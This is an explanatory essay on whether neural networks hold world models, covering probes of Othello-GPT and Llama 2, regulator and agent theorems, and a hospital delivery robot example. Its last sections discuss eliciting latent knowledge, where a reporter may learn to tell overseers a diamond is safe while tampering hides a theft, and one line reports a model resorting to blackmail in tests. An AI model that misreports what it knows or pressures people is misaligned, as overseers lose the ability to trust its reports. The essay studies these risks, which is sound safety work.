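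Researchers have found the same thing in other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a successful linear probe on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. Using a method that needs no labelled boards, they matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy. They also found that the models had learned similar features.

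### Rules of thumb inside the network

Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer of Othello-GPT at which the probe had all 64 squares right with the earliest at which the network had all the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game, the moves increasingly often came first. In those cases, the order is the reverse of the natural account, in which the network works out the board and then picks moves that are legal on it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites a series of studies for this two-step procedure.

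Late in a game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut can predict legal moves without the full board. Editing the board late in the game still changed the network's moves as expected, with 0.112 errors against 1.988. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several mechanisms for the same job.

Othello-GPT also computes its internal representation of the board using rules of thumb. Researchers who traced individual neurons found one that follows roughly this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is sometimes wrong, for instance when B4 belongs to the player. Later layers correct these errors. The rule applies only to that part of the board. A person who knew the rules of Othello would apply the same principle everywhere, but Othello-GPT seems to have a large collection of local rules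 that together are nearly always right.

Othello-GPT therefore has a world model by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, as they say themselves. They add that the network also relies on brittle heuristics, and that when the definition holds only approximately, the world model explains only part of the behaviour. In this sense, a network "has a world model" if it represents certain facts and its output depends on them. It may have worked out those facts by a method that fails in unfamiliar cases, and it may also be able to produce the same output in other ways.

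Both gaps matter in the corridor. The robot's network could infer "occupied" from an upright shape, a moving shadow or a pair of shoes, and be right on every ordinary day, but a patient lying under a grey blanket might match none of these. The network could also have learned that dark corridors are nearly always empty, and send the robot in at night without using its representation of who is there.

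### Maps in language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of real places inside Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. They fed it the names of 39,585 places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the model's internal activity at the end of the name. For the largest model, the probes reached an R² of 0.91 on places they had not seen. (An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.) Probes for the year in which historical figures died reached 0.84, but those for locations within New York City reached only 0.36.

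Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged that Llama 2 might represent only which country a place is in, and that the probe might have learned where the countries are. They tested this by withholding whole countries from the probe's training. Normally, the probe put an average of about 7% of other places closer to a place's true location than the place itself. For places in withheld countries, this rose to 16%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The probe tended to put the withheld countries in the right direction but at the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model itself represents geography. They also wrote that these representations "do not constitute a dynamic causal world model in their own right".

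A more basic objection is that word statistics already contain a rough map, because texts tend to mention nearby places together. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg used this result as an example of a world model that researchers had not yet shown to be learned. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, has since measured how much of this map word statistics contain. The study replaced the activity of Llama 2 with static word vectors, which record what other words each word tends to appear with and stay the same in every context. The vector for a place was the average of the vectors for the words in its name.

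| What the probe reads | R² for latitude | R² for longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Nothing but the correct country, with its average position as the answer | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Word vectors account for more than half of the model's score. The last row is more damaging, because a program given only each place's country would beat Llama 2. When Barenholtz withheld whole continents, the probes on every representation did worse than a constant guess. Static vectors for Wikipedia articles, which represent places that share a name separately, closed most of the gap with Llama 2, reaching an R² of 0.79. Their typical error was still 2,448 kilometres, against 758 for Llama 2.

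Llama 2 may still have a map despite this comparison. After Barenholtz removed everything in the model's activity that reflected a place's country, a new probe could still put places within a country in roughly the right order, with a correlation of about 0.5. Word vectors are also learned from text, so their success shows that a far simpler system learns much of the same map. The largest model Barenholtz tested dates from 2023, and today's much larger models may do better on withheld continents.

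Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain where the map comes from. They prove that if how often two words appear together depends only on the distance between the places or times they name, the word vectors form a regular shape. Months form a circle and years a curved line, and a linear probe can recover coordinates. The same shapes appear in large language models. The circle of months remained even when they deleted every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words vary with the seasons. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) introduces a probe for finding such curved shapes directly and tests it on Llama 2 with Gurnee and Tegmark's data.

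Interventions provide a different kind of evidence, which Barenholtz's comparison does not address. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama 2 that tracks when songs, films and books came out, and by fixing its value they could change the decade the model gave for a work. Barenholtz also discusses a 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues, who found patterns that predict which emotion a character in a story feels. Word vectors could do part of this too, picking the right one of twelve emotions in similar stories 41% to 51% of the time, against 8% for random guessing. But Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the patterns influence the model's behavior, including how often it resorts to blackmail in tests, and nobody can test for that influence with word vectors.

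The robot is more like the Othello example than the map, because it has to track a state that keeps changing. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes such states from fixed facts. A network can store the location of Paris once, but it has to keep updating its representation of who is in the corridor.

### When training produces such a representation

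*When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) proves conditions under which a network will represent the hidden facts behind its data. The paper treats the world as a list of facts, each with the value +1 or −1. It measures a task's complexity by its degree, the largest number of facts one has to multiply together to solve it. It assumes that training finds the solution with the lowest total degree, because experiments suggest that networks tend to learn simple solutions.

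Representing the hidden facts never simplifies the solution to a single task, so it gives the network no advantage. It can help when there are many tasks, because the network can work out the facts once and reuse them.

It is less obvious why the network should represent those facts instead of some scrambled version of them. Let o be +1 if the corridor is occupied and −1 if it isn't, and let k be +1 if a side door is open and −1 if it isn't. A network could store o and k, or it could store the same information as o and the product o × k. Storing k makes it easier to answer whether the door is open, because recovering k from the product takes a multiplication, while storing the product makes it easier to answer whether o and k are equal. Averaged over every possible task, all such choices are equally good, but Zhang, Chen and Chen argue that real tasks are more often simple. If simple tasks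 get even slightly more weight, and the number of tasks grows without limit, the best solution stores the facts themselves, though possibly in a different order or with reversed signs. A linear probe could then read every one of them.

The theory fits the experiments fairly well. Othello-GPT in effect has 60 tasks at every move, one for each square where a player might move, and a language model has to predict text on every subject. A robot trained only to deliver medicines has something closer to a single task, so the theory gives no reason to expect it to contain a readable representation of who is in the corridor.

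The theorem also assumes that the input determines all the hidden facts, but a camera image doesn't determine who is standing behind a pillar. The proof requires some tasks whose answer is a single hidden fact, although the three researchers suspect this is often unnecessary. If a network's design doesn't suit the tasks, the network can encode the facts in a form too complicated for a simple probe to find. The theory helps explain why such representations are common, but the hospital can't use it to determine whether its robot has one.

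### Checking a claim about the robot's network

The officer can start by asking how the manufacturer decided which corridors were occupied. The labels used to train and test the probe have to come from something other than the robot's camera, such as an overhead sensor or a person standing in the corridor. If staff label the robot's own images, they will mark a corridor as empty when a nurse is hidden behind a trolley, and the probe will be scored as correct for the same mistake.

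The manufacturer should then report how many occupied corridors the probe missed, along with the results of some baseline methods on the same images. The baselines should include always answering "empty", the same probe on an untrained network, and a probe that sees only simple features of the input, such as the time of day and the brightness of the image. The last baseline serves the same purpose as the word vectors did for the map. If time and brightness predict occupancy almost as well as the network's activity does, the probe may be detecting little more than the times when corridors are usually busy.

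To get evidence that extends beyond the test data, the manufacturer can leave whole groups of cases out of the probe's training and test it on them. It might train the probe on three wards and test it on a fourth, or leave out all the night shifts and everyone in a wheelchair. If the probe fails on the fourth ward, engineers can retrain it with some recordings from there. If the retrained probe succeeds where the untrained network's probe still fails, that would show that the network represents occupancy on that ward in a form the old probe could not read, and that any monitor relying on the old probe would have missed people there.

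The number of test images that show an occupied corridor matters more than the total number of images. If 3% of images show an occupied corridor, a test of 100,000 images has about 3,000 of them. A probe that misses none of these probably misses fewer than about 1 in 1,000 occupied corridors, as with 3,000 clean entries in the mock corridor. This holds only if the images are independent, and 50 frames of one nurse walking past are closer to a single case.

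Interventions can show whether the robot acts on what the probe reads. In an empty mock corridor, engineers can shift the network's activity towards "occupied" and see whether the robot waits. They should also try random shifts of the same size, because almost any large disturbance might make the robot stop. Then they can put a dummy in the corridor, shift the activity towards "empty", and see whether the robot drives in. If it still stops, it may have another way of detecting people, or the engineers may have edited too few layers.

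The robot's policy determines how it acts on the representation, unless the hospital connects the probe to the brakes, as some safety proposals would in effect do. If training rewarded punctual deliveries more than it penalised near misses, a robot that is running late may enter the corridor even though its network correctly represents the nurse standing there. The manufacturer can look for such cases by running the probe during normal work and finding trips on which it read "occupied" and the robot went in anyway. Interventions can miss these cases, because occupancy may affect the robot's decision without determining it.

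## The world model inferred from what a system does

A manufacturer may refuse to let the hospital examine the robot's network. The safety officer can still watch where the robot goes, give it tasks and see how it copes with changes. Some researchers argue that behaviour alone can show that a system has a world model, because no system could perform so well without one. They mean the model implied by the system's behaviour, which an outsider can reconstruct from its choices.

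### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early version of the argument has a title that became a slogan. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a system that can be in various states, a regulator that responds with actions, and an outcome that depends on both. In one of their examples, the system is the traffic around an airport and the regulator is the control tower. They measured the regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes:

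H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as outcomes become more varied. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator achieves a lower entropy.

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given state with the same action. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responded to the same state with different actions that led to different outcomes. It could then use the action with the likelier outcome more often, which would make the probabilities more unequal and so lower the entropy of the outcomes. But an optimal regulator already minimizes that entropy, so all the actions it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them. Conant and Ashby call the resulting regulator a model of the system because its actions are a function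 of the system's states.

But such a function can be constant. Suppose the only outcomes are "collision" and "no collision". A robot that never leaves the pharmacy has no collisions, so the entropy of its outcomes is zero and it is an optimal regulator of the corridor. It responds identically to every state of the corridor, yet by this definition it is a model of the corridor. A robot that hit someone on every trip would also be optimal, because entropy measures how predictable the outcomes are, not how good they are.

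Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some equally successful regulators are not models, and described these as unnecessarily complex. According to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, an online essay, their paper has more than 1,700 citations but never states clearly what it shows. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth calls the slogan false if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables from information about them. On Wentworth's reading, the proof shows only that an optimal regulator without unnecessary noise is equivalent to one that first works out the system's state and then acts accordingly, though the regulator may arrive at the same actions in some other way. Wentworth's repaired theorem adds a condition under which the regulator must build a model internally.

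Another repair treats the model as an observer's interpretation of the system. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having a model. But if every successful regulator has a model in this sense, saying that a robot has one adds little to saying that it performs its task.

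### Agents that adapt to changes

Later theorems assume much more about what the agent can do, so they imply more about what it must have learned. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that if an agent makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

A causal model describes what causes what, as well as which things tend to occur together. In the hospital, the corridor tends to be busier when side doors are open. This might be because people open the doors on their way out, or because an open door encourages people to wander out. Recordings of ordinary days may fit both explanations equally well. If the hospital wedges all the doors open for the summer, a robot can predict how busy the corridor will be only if its model contains the right explanation.

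Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a single decision after its environment changes. The agent knows which change has occurred but gets no practice afterwards. Each change is an intervention that alters a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing it at one value, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent's regret, δ, is the difference between the best achievable expected score and its own. If its regret is zero under all these changes, then in almost all environments an outsider who knows the scoring rule can recover the causes and probabilities of everything that affects the score. If the regret is small, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to it, and the model may omit weak causal links.

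The recovery finds the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose the robot must decide whether to go or wait before it can see the corridor. Going scores 1 if the corridor is empty and −9 if it is occupied, and waiting scores 0, so the robot should go only if the chance of meeting someone is below 10%. The officer tells it that, with probability q, a porter has just cleared the corridor. If the corridor would otherwise be occupied with probability p, the chance of meeting someone is (1 − q) × p. The officer raises q until the robot switches from waiting to going. If it switches at q = 0.75, then 0.25 × p = 0.1, so p is 40%. For an optimal robot, this is the true probability and not just the robot's estimate.

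The theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, which is a strong requirement. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. This assumption fits one of Richens and Everitt's examples, a doctor who sorts patients by risk after moving to a new ward, but not a robot that makes people step aside. They expect that the theorem can be extended to cases where the decision does affect the environment.

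### Agents that pursue many goals

In Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, the environment stays the same and the goals vary. The agent acts repeatedly, and its actions can change the environment. The theorem assumes that:

- the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition function never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
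- the agent sees the whole state and does not choose actions at random;
- a goal is a sequence of subgoals, each to be reached now, at the next step or eventually, or a choice between several such sequences;
- for every goal with at most n subgoals in sequence, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

The number n is called the depth of the goal. In this theorem, δ measures the agent's shortfall as a fraction of the best achievable result. From the agent's choices alone, an outsider can then calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

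|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

To see how, suppose the officer wants to know how often somebody appears in the corridor when the robot enters it. The officer gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can flash a green lamp and then make 100 entries with somebody appearing on at most k of them, or flash a red lamp and then make 100 entries with somebody appearing on more than k. The robot has to choose a lamp first, so its choice shows which result it is aiming for. If somebody appears 5% of the time, an optimal robot flashes red for every k up to 4 and green from 5 onwards. The officer can then divide 5 by 100 to get the right answer before the robot makes any entries.

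A robot with some regret may switch a little too early or too late, and the bound limits how much this matters. Each entry takes two subgoals (getting to the corridor entrance and going in, then the result), and the lamp takes one, so 100 entries make a goal of depth 201. The bound gives:

| True probability | Depth n | δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21 | 0.1 | 7.3 percentage points |
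| 5% | 201 | 0.1 | 2.3 points |
| 5% | 2,001 | 0.1 | 0.7 points |
| 5% | 201 | 0.9 | 6.9 points |
| 0.01% | 201 | 0.1 | 0.1 points |

The choices of an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9) still contain an accurate model if the agent's goals are deep enough. But in the last row, the possible error is ten times the probability itself. Many of the events that matter most to a safety officer are unlikely, and Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with some regret or goals of limited depth need not learn about unlikely transitions.

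The theorem does not cover short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve at the next step, its choices put no useful limit on any transition probability. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. A robot that picks the left-hand corridor because it is more likely to be clear would make the same choice whether the left and right corridors had 90% and 80% chances of being clear or 2% and 1%. In the lamp example, the robot has to compare numbers of successes over many attempts, so the probability itself affects its choice.

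They also tried the method on agents that did not meet the assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing. The recovered models were still accurate on average when the agents did well on average at deep goals, and the average error fell with depth at about the rate in the formula.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. Otherwise an agent could toss a coin to choose its lamp, achieve at least half the best success rate and reveal nothing. The bound is looser for such agents, at about 4.3 percentage points instead of 2.3 for a 5% event at depth 201 with δ = 0.1. Cifuentes also shows that for agents that do not randomise, each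 goal needs to offer a choice between only two sequences, whereas the original proof used goals that combined enormous numbers of them.

The extension also covers agents that cannot see the whole state. Surprisingly, it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the real state. An agent that wanders at random will eventually make its 100 attempts, and the only skill it needs is choosing the better bet at the start. It may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A robot whose task is to keep people out of its camera image therefore need not have learned anything about a nurse behind a door. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

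The two theorems by Richens and colleagues guarantee different knowledge. They note that an agent can plan perfectly for every goal if it knows how likely doors and people are to change together, even if it doesn't know which causes the other. It needs to know the causal direction only when somebody changes the environment. They also say their proof shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses this model to plan.

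### Testing whether a model keeps track of the state

Other researchers have found systems that perform impressively without a coherent model. A common behavioural test checks whether the next move a system predicts is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of Connect-4 to show that passing this test can be weak evidence of a world model. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random has no model of the board, but if each column holds 1,000 discs, its choice is legal in more than 99% of positions.

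Their own tests are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about systems with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. If no state is listed twice, then for any two states, the rules allow some sequence of moves from one but not from the other. The sequence may be long, so checking one move at a time can miss the difference.

An example is a robot on a row of four floor tiles, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. It starts on tile 1 and can step left (L) or right (R), but not off either end. The histories R and RRL both take it to tile 2, and RR takes it to tile 3.

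The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after histories that lead to the same state. R and RRL both leave the robot on tile 2, so the model scores 1 for this pair if it allows exactly the same continuations after both. It scores 0 if, for example, it allows two more steps to the right after R but not after RRL.

The distinction test checks whether a model separates histories that lead to different states, such as R (tile 2) and RR (tile 3). The robot can step either way from both tiles, so checking only the next move cannot distinguish them. But two steps to the right are possible from tile 2 and not from tile 3. Recall is the share of such sequences that the model allows only after the history that makes them possible. Precision is the share of sequences the model allows after only one of the histories that are in fact possible after only that history. A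 model that always allows both L and R has a recall of zero.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. They trained three transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next direction in a route. One learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and one from random walks. On new trips, 96% to 99% of the routes they produced were valid, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

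The researchers then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one, always leaving a route to the destination.

| | Shortest routes | Altered distances | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Probe reads the current intersection correctly | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
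| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes with no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Detours at 1% of turns | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Detours at 10% of turns | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Detours at 50% of turns | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Detours at 75% of turns | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The model trained on shortest routes would have passed both of the older tests, since its turns were legal and a probe could read its position from its internal activity. But it was almost useless once one turn in ten was changed.

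Vafa and colleagues also drew the map of Manhattan that each model's routes implied. The map from the random-walk model had streets running in impossible directions, including some labelled north-west that headed east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. To check whether a few mistakes could explain this, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the rate the model made them. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one.

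The random-walk model is the hardest to interpret because it failed the compression test half the time and implied an impossible map, yet still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced. A model with an incoherent map can therefore still succeed at a given task. Across these three models, the distinction scores better predicted how well a model handled detours than the compression scores did.

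Training data made a similar difference in Othello. A network trained on synthetic games did well on both tests and kept playing almost perfectly when its moves were changed, while one trained on championship games did badly on the tests and failed as soon as its moves were changed. Vafa and colleagues also gave seating puzzles to large language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating, but its compression score was only 0.21. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about what could come next.

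### Orbits without Newton's law

A system may track the state well enough for its training task but not use it when learning something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training a model further on small sets of examples and observing how it generalised. If it has learned the right world model, it should give the same answers for inputs that correspond to the same state.

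Researchers trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a formula-searching program to find the law its predictions followed. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which depends on only one of the masses and not on distance. When the researchers gave a simpler model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

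Training a transformer on Othello did not help it generalise by board position. It scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect, while an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. When the researchers trained another type of network to reconstruct the board, the boards it produced were often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. It had apparently learned as much about the board as it needed for its original task. These results are compatible with the experiments in which editing Othello-GPT's internal board changed its moves, because those experiments tested the task the network was trained for.

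In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure on orbits to the network's design. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and began training with no information about which intervals were next to each other. Its representation of position was still poor after training, so it could not calculate distances or forces. Liu and colleagues gave the network continuous coordinates and added noise to its training inputs so that it learned to tolerate small errors. They also varied how many of the planet's past positions it received. Given many, it fitted an ellipse to them, as Kepler had done, but given only a few, it learned to represent forces, as Newton had.

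The failure was therefore not a limit of transformers in general. But Liu and colleagues already knew which law they were looking for and could choose a design to suit it, and nobody has an equivalent law for people in a hospital corridor. Their result also shows that two networks can predict ordinary orbits by different methods. If a passing star pulled a planet off course, the network that continued the old ellipse should go wrong, while the one that calculated forces would have a better chance of adjusting.

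### How the findings fit together

The theorems and the experiments do not contradict each other, because the theorems assume an agent that is competent at many goals and the taxi models had learned one task. The theorem of Richens and colleagues requires competence at all goals like "go to the station, but pass the library first", up to a given depth. A model that produces valid routes only 8% of the time when one turn in ten changes is unlikely to be good at such goals, and the theorem implies nothing about what an agent without that competence has learned.

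The experiments even support the general idea behind the theorems. The random-walk model was trained on far more varied routes than the others, and it was much better at distinguishing states and handling detours.

Even with a competent agent, an outsider could recover an accurate transition function and still find pairs of histories on which the agent fails the compression test. The theorem concerns the agent's chance of success from the start of a task, so it allows the agent to behave differently after two histories that lead to the same state, as long as the resulting mistakes are rare enough to keep its overall success rate high.

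The capability of today's AI agents therefore does not by itself show that they have accurate world models. That conclusion also requires a value for δ, a range of goals and an environment that fits the assumptions. A hospital does not fit them, because it changes over time and no robot sees all of it. Cifuentes has relaxed the requirement that the agent see everything, but not the requirement that the transition function stay fixed.

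### What a verifier has to check

The officer should first check which goals the robot can accept. If it accepts only the name of a ward, nobody can ask it to choose between lamps, and success at deliveries is evidence about only one narrow family of goals. If it accepts more varied instructions, the officer can test sequences of them, such as visiting two wards in a given order or taking one route unless it is blocked. Success on longer sequences reveals more about what the robot has learned.

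Regret is harder to measure than success because it depends on the best result any robot could achieve, which depends on the unknown transition function. When success rates are high, the officer can still put a useful upper limit on regret. If the robot achieves a goal in 95% of trials, its δ for that goal can be at most about 0.05, because no robot can succeed more than 100% of the time. The limit is less useful in the lamp test, where even a perfect robot succeeds only about half the time near the switching point. From a 50% success rate, the officer can conclude only that δ is at most 0.5. The estimated probability of a 5% event at depth 201 could then be off by up to 3.1 percentage points.

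The officer should also compare the error bound with the risk the hospital cares about. If the event happens once in 10,000 entries and δ is 0.1, the officer needs goals of depth 22,000, or about 11,000 entries each, to reduce the error bound to the size of the event's probability. Since a good average across goals can hide complete failure at a few, the officer needs separate results for the goals that involve people.

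The officer can test whether the robot keeps track of its surroundings by creating the same situation in different ways. A nurse might reach the same spot from a side room on one run and from the far end of the corridor on another, then behave identically from there. If the robot's later choices differ, it may be responding to how the situation arose rather than to the situation itself. The officer can also stage two situations that look alike at first but differ in what can safely happen several steps later. For example, a side room might be empty in one and contain a patient about to leave in the other. The robot must have seen the patient go in, because otherwise it couldn't tell the two situations apart.

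Finally, the officer should change the environment by closing a corridor, wedging a door open, moving the pharmacy's exit, or interrupting the robot halfway and sending it another way. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent knows what has changed, so the officer should run each test both with and without telling the robot. If the robot does well only when told, that would suggest it can use the information but cannot discover the change itself. Each change provides evidence about the variables it affects, so good performance with a closed corridor is little evidence of how the robot would handle a new type of door.

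A robot that fails these tests may still have learned something about its environment. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may have an accurate model of its environment and still plan badly, so a probe might find knowledge that the agent's behaviour does not show. If the robot cannot act on that knowledge, it may be as dangerous in the hospital as a robot that lacks it.

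## Safety proposals that rely on what an AI itself knows

If a robot's network contains knowledge that its behaviour does not show, people might make the robot safer by accessing that knowledge directly. Three proposals build on this idea. In each, "world model" means what the AI has learned about the world, and the safeguard is meant to rely on that same knowledge. The hospital would find out from the robot, or from another AI, whether a plan is dangerous.

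These proposals protect people only if the relevant knowledge exists in the system, the system reports it faithfully, and it is true. If a hospital robot's network represents a corridor as empty when a nurse is standing in it, the robot can faithfully answer "empty" and still drive into the nurse.

### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. It plans with a learned predictor of what its camera will show. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to such videos.

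A plan that stops the thief leads to a video of a diamond on its pedestal, but so does a plan that lets the thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The model correctly predicts what the camera will show, so this is not model exploitation. The problem arises because people judge the plan by the video, which doesn't show the theft.

Christiano and his co-authors argue that the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a system to report such facts. They start by adding a "reporter", which uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

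A reporter resembles a probe, but people who train probes have the correct labels, as the Othello researchers did. ELK is about situations that nobody can label correctly.

### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious method is to train the reporter on situations that people understand and hope it stays honest in situations they don't. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator reads what the predictor represents and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video.

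Suppose the delivery robot plans using a model that predicts an overhead camera's video, and staff watch the video to label whether anyone is in the corridor.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Staff's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corridor is empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| A nurse stands in plain view | Occupied | Occupied | Occupied |
| A tall trolley hides the nurse from the camera | Occupied | Empty | Empty |

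If the training data contain only the first two situations, both reporters get a perfect score, so the score gives no reason to prefer either. If 20 of 10,000 examples are of the third kind, the direct translator is marked wrong on those 20 and the human simulator on none. Training then favours the human simulator, and more labels from the same staff would not help.

Better labels help only up to a point. A person who planned the tampering could label the result more accurately, because the planner knows things that an observer would miss. But a reporter could also do well on these examples by simulating an observer who checks for every trick a person might think of. That reporter would still fail if the AI used a trick that no person would understand, such as corrupting the computer's memory through an obscure property of its transistors. AI assistants could teach people more, but the predictor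 might learn such facts faster than anyone could explain them.

Another approach is to penalise features that a human simulator is likely to have, such as complexity. A complexity penalty seems to favour the direct translator, which needs only something like a dictionary, over the simulator, which needs a whole model of human reasoning. However, the dictionary may grow as predictors get larger and their concepts move away from human ones, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the penalty could eventually favour the simulator.

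A cleverer penalty discourages the reporter from waiting for the finished video. The predictor presumably computes where the diamond is before it computes what the camera will show, so an honest reporter can answer earlier. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a thief first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether the thief will take it, so the fastest reporter answers "safe".

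These are thought experiments, and nobody trained a reporter for them. The three researchers rejected any proposal if they could conceive of a single case in which it failed, but they thought it plausible that even the simplest training would produce an honest reporter. Their argument shows that a perfect score on easy questions does not establish honesty on hard ones, but it gives no estimate of how often training would go wrong.

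The proposal combines two meanings of "world model", a learned predictor and an internal representation of state. It infers from the predictor's success that the network represents things the camera cannot see. This inference is reasonable only if those things affect what the camera shows later. If the nurse stays behind the trolley until the predicted video ends, the network can predict the video just as well without representing her, and in that case even a perfect translator could not report anything about her.

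### Reading the whole world model

Thane Ruthenis's online essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* proposes making everything the AI knows readable, which would remove the need for a trained reporter. Ruthenis argues that it would be enough for researchers to see and edit every concept in the AI's world model, even if they could not read its goals or plans. They could find the concept for something people care about but no sensor measures directly, such as whether a patient is well, and train the AI to pursue that instead of a good-looking video. They could also discard everything except the world model and train a new policy on it, so that the policy would not inherit the old AI's goals.

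This is feasible only if the AI keeps its knowledge in one place, separate from its goals and habits. Ruthenis expects capable AIs to do so because any fact may matter for any plan. For example, an AI arguing with its chess opponent during a game could use the argument to distract them. Since many parts of the AI would need to use the same knowledge, that knowledge should also have a consistent format. Researchers who had worked out the format could then read all the knowledge at once.

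They would still need to recognise the concepts they found. For this, Ruthenis relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that good summaries of the world depend mainly on the world itself, so different minds converge on the same concepts. Trees vary in shape and in where they grow, but only within limits, and any mind that has to predict trees benefits from learning those limits. An AI should therefore end up with something like the human concept of a tree.

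The evidence that language models have a unified world model is mixed. Ruthenis cites an experiment in which researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model answered questions about the tower as if it were in Rome, but did not mention the tower when asked about Rome. It should have done so if it kept its facts about Rome together. Ruthenis suspects that researchers have not yet found the unified world model, and that only more capable AIs need one. The edited model was much weaker than today's models, so the result is poor evidence about whether they have one.

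The seven language models that Yuan and Søgaard trained on Othello converged on similar features. But another network predicted planets' orbits without learning Newton's law, so accurate prediction does not guarantee that a network has the concepts people would use.

Ruthenis also points out that people can sort the same world in incompatible ways. For example, someone who groups humans by country gets useful concepts but cannot derive the concept of a mathematician from them. A commenter replied that an AI might therefore have several rough matches for a human concept, or none, depending on its training. Interpretability would then not be enough, and researchers would also have to influence how the AI learned. Ruthenis accepted that "human values" might be this muddled, but expected other targets to be more definite, such as willingness to accept correction or doing what a person means by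 an instruction.

Another commenter was very optimistic about finding objects such as chairs in a world model but very pessimistic about finding human values, arguing that inferring people's values from their behavior leaves far too many possibilities open. The corridor rule needs only concepts like "person" and "inside", which are much closer to "chair" than to human values. A rule against distressing patients would be a harder test of the hypothesis.

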